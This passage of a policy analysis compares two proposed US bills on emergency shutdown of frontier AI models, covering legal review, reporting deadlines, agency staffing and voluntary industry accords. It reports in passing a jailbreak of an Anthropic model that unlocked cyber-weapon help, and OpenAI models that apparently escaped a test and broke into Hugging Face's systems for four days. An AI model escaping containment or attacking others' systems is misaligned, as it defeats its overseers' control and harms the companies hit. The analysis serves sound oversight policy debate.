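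The two sides would still have argued about whether the jailbreak of Fable 5 was dangerous enough. Anthropic said that other public models could do what the jailbreak unlocked. The bill partly supports that defence, because it counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help is "not publicly available". But it excludes harmless public information only when people can get it from a source other than an AI model like these, so officials could reply that a rival's equally risky model doesn't make Fable safe. That reading would at least keep the legal standard from weakening each time another company released a dangerous model, but Congress should state more clearly which argument it favours.

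The bigger weakness is that the bill requires only final orders to be published, and a single provisional order would have covered the whole June episode. The Secretary would have had to send Congress a copy within three days, but customers might have learned no more about the government's reasons than they did in June.

Courts couldn't have helped either, because the bill bars them from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. A Secretary who wanted to avoid a judge could let the provisional order lapse after 45 days. The Secretary couldn't then repeat it on the same facts, but 45 days would be long enough to do serious damage to a company launching a product.

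There is an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It isn't clear that this exception would cover a company claiming that officials used a valid law to punish it for its opinions. This matters in practice because Anthropic won on that argument against the Pentagon in August.

Keeping judges out at the start makes sense, because if a system is spreading, a court that pauses the order for a week may make any later ruling pointless. But 45 days is a long time to rely on a hearing officer picked by the Secretary. The Kill Switch Act is better balanced. A company could go straight to a federal appeals court, and its petition to the department would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to answer the petition, and silence would count as a refusal.

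The FRONTIER Act would also bar anyone in the executive branch, including the president, from using another law to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law specifically referred to section 8. This looks like a direct response to the June letter. Officials might still avoid the limit by giving a different reason, and Lutnick's letter rested partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models.

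The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have allowed the June order. Nobody suggested that Fable had resisted shutdown or pursued its own goals, and no attack had caused the damage the act requires, so Homeland Security would have had to wait for one. That would have spared Anthropic's customers, but the same rule would make officials wait even if a jailbreak really gave thousands of people a new way to attack hospitals.

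### The July incident under each bill

The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cited the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Their bill might not have covered that attack, because a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

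Homeland Security could reasonably answer that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could argue that the test was still going on. Adding a sentence to the bill stating that an escape from a test counts as an incident would settle this.

The reporting deadline is a more serious problem. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI's models were loose for four days, so the company could have obeyed the law without telling Homeland Security until more than a week after the emergency ended.

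The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it could reach an unreleased model, but the danger would have to be much greater. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, criticizes it for letting the government see many incidents but act only on large ones. It notes that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. The gap is real but probably smaller than this suggests, because section 8 requires only a risk of great harm. Models breaking into other companies' systems with nobody in control might meet that test before doing $1 billion of damage.

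In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the incident by proposing to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Rules that stop a model from escaping could be more useful than a faster response after it escapes.

Both bills target companies, so they are weakest when no company controls the model. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a model and bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer defy it. That might include a cloud company that kept the model running. It is much less clear that the order would bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights, or a firm that had adapted the model and lost control of it, as in the Brown University example. Neither bill explicitly gives officials the power to have a data centre turned off.

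### Where the bills stand

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police". Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

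That month the Senate blocked the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, which would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut down their AI systems. Giella also reports an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who said AI systems could not yet take over computers on their own and resist being shut down. Gates wanted mandatory monitoring instead. Monitoring is a sensible priority, since nobody can stop a system they haven't noticed, but it doesn't help much unless someone has the power to act on what it finds.

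At the end of November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. His influence grew when House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting, which several Democrats disliked. On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a revision that would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. The original version had a drawback for emergencies, because a report to a state government might be the only other warning if a company or a federal office failed to act.

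Any bill that doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which may be friendlier. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But before the election Trump threatened to veto the Democrats' bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A shutdown law would therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

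If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security might not be able to use the Kill Switch Act in the worst emergencies, because the FRONTIER Act would reserve those for Commerce. A cross-reference between the bills would fix this, but the departments would still need to agree on who calls the company.

### Promises instead of a law

For now the government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models but included no agreed way to withdraw a model after release. Ten days later, officials turned to export controls.

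On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on model safety with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of several voluntary measures that the industry and the White House adopted while binding rules stalled in Congress. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

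Even so, the auditors could help with one of June's worst problems, which was that officials had a few hours to judge a claim about a model most of them had never examined. An auditor who already knew the model could test such a claim quickly and would have less reason than the developer to play it down. But the auditor would have to be free to tell the government what it found. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers' outside verifiers to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Three days is a long time in a fast-moving emergency, but the bill doesn't stop a verifier from reporting on the first day.

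The voluntary measures do much less to address the other failures. A company's promise to hire an auditor doesn't establish when officials may order a shutdown or when customers will get the model back. It also doesn't give the company a hearing if officials pressure it in private.

In October Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Defense Department, Scott Kupor of OPM and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January.

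The task force could decide in advance which official calls which company. One of its members, Kupor, could help other agencies hire specialists quickly. But another member, Michael, had publicly insulted Anthropic's chief executive, so the company would have trouble believing that an order he supported was impartial.

Trahan argues for giving responsibility to Commerce partly because the work would then happen "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies. This is a fair argument for an ordinary regulator but a weaker one for emergencies, because the evidence may be secret whichever department signs the order, and the June order came from Commerce with no public explanation.

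### The people who would do the work

CISA had roughly 3,400 employees when Trump took office and lost about a third of them within a year. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, barely shrank overall in 2025 because its immigration and border agencies are much larger and the layoff order had spared them.

The Kill Switch Act would give CISA, now a smaller agency, 90 days to write rules on shutdown capabilities and decide which companies they cover, and another 90 to publish voluntary standards. After each order, CISA would also have to verify that the company had complied. For a large developer, this might mean checking that no copy of a model was still running on any of thousands of machines. That takes different skills from helping a water company recover from a hack, and although CISA could learn them, it probably couldn't do so during the emergency.

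The FRONTIER Act would rely on an office at the Commerce Department that doesn't exist yet. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in its list of definitions and gives the holder most of the work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis of the staffing problem, lists duties that include writing the rules for developers' safety plans, licensing the outside verifiers, setting up a confidential channel for incident reports, reviewing all the reports, and advising the Secretary on emergency orders.

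The rules would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Section 8 has no waiting period of its own, so the Secretary might be able to order a shutdown before the office had its first technical expert or any licensed verifier could send a warning. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. A new Under Secretary with few staff would find it hard to slow down a determined Secretary.

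Commerce already has some experts at its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examined Fable's safeguards in June. They are the obvious people to check a claim like Amazon's, but the bill doesn't specify how the new office would work with them.

The department's export control work gives less reason for confidence. Lau and colleagues report that a New York Times investigation in November found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. By 11 May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

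These approvals could be the result of too few staff to vet the buyers, or of policy. The administration had agreed to the sales after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and more licensing officers wouldn't have changed that decision. Either way, the same department would decide whether a frontier model was too dangerous to run.

### How many experts does an emergency need?

People who think the 2025 cuts weakened the government's crisis response can point out that an AI emergency probably won't be easy to recognize. It may look like a series of hacked companies or failed computer systems. Someone has to notice the pattern, call the hospitals and utilities affected, and work out whether a person or an AI system is behind it. Staff who have handled many ordinary attacks are likely to be better at this, and CISA has lost a lot of them.

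The outages of November 2026 were a small test of the government's readiness. Clayton said officials had investigated and found neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated operation by a foreign state. The government could therefore still reach a conclusion within days, though outsiders can't easily check whether it was right. According to Giella, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at Vanderbilt University, warned in the Washington Post that such mostly harmless failures could one day turn into a much bigger disaster.

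The opposing view is that the government needs only a few good experts, because the companies would do the rest. The events of June partly support this, since a handful of officials and one letter were enough to take two models offline in an evening. OpenAI contained the July incident itself, and in September it paused training of its most capable models, as Lau and colleagues report. The training pause is better evidence of cooperation than the pause in cryptography research, because training new models is central to OpenAI's business. But OpenAI chose to pause after a public argument about slowing down, so the pause doesn't show that it would stop if an official asked and it disagreed.

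Agencies can also borrow staff, as the short-staffed FDIC did from Silicon Valley Bank. But the FDIC had about 70 people whose job was to prepare for a failure like that bank's, and they could draw on the rest of the agency, which closes banks as part of its regular work.

The two views are partly about different stages of an emergency. Very few people are needed to decide to stop a model and tell a willing developer to do it, as long as one of them can test the evidence. Much more of the work comes afterwards, when officials have to arrange working exemptions, look for other copies, confirm that the company has complied and decide when it is safe to restart. They can't rely on the developer for that work if it has lost control of the model or won't cooperate.

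A small team might be enough for a repeat of June. For anything harder, the government would need people who had practised together, and the agencies could start practising without waiting for Congress. CISA and CAISI could ask one of the companies that signed the accord to withdraw a little-used model for an hour, keep a few named customers connected, and let government staff check that the withdrawal had worked.
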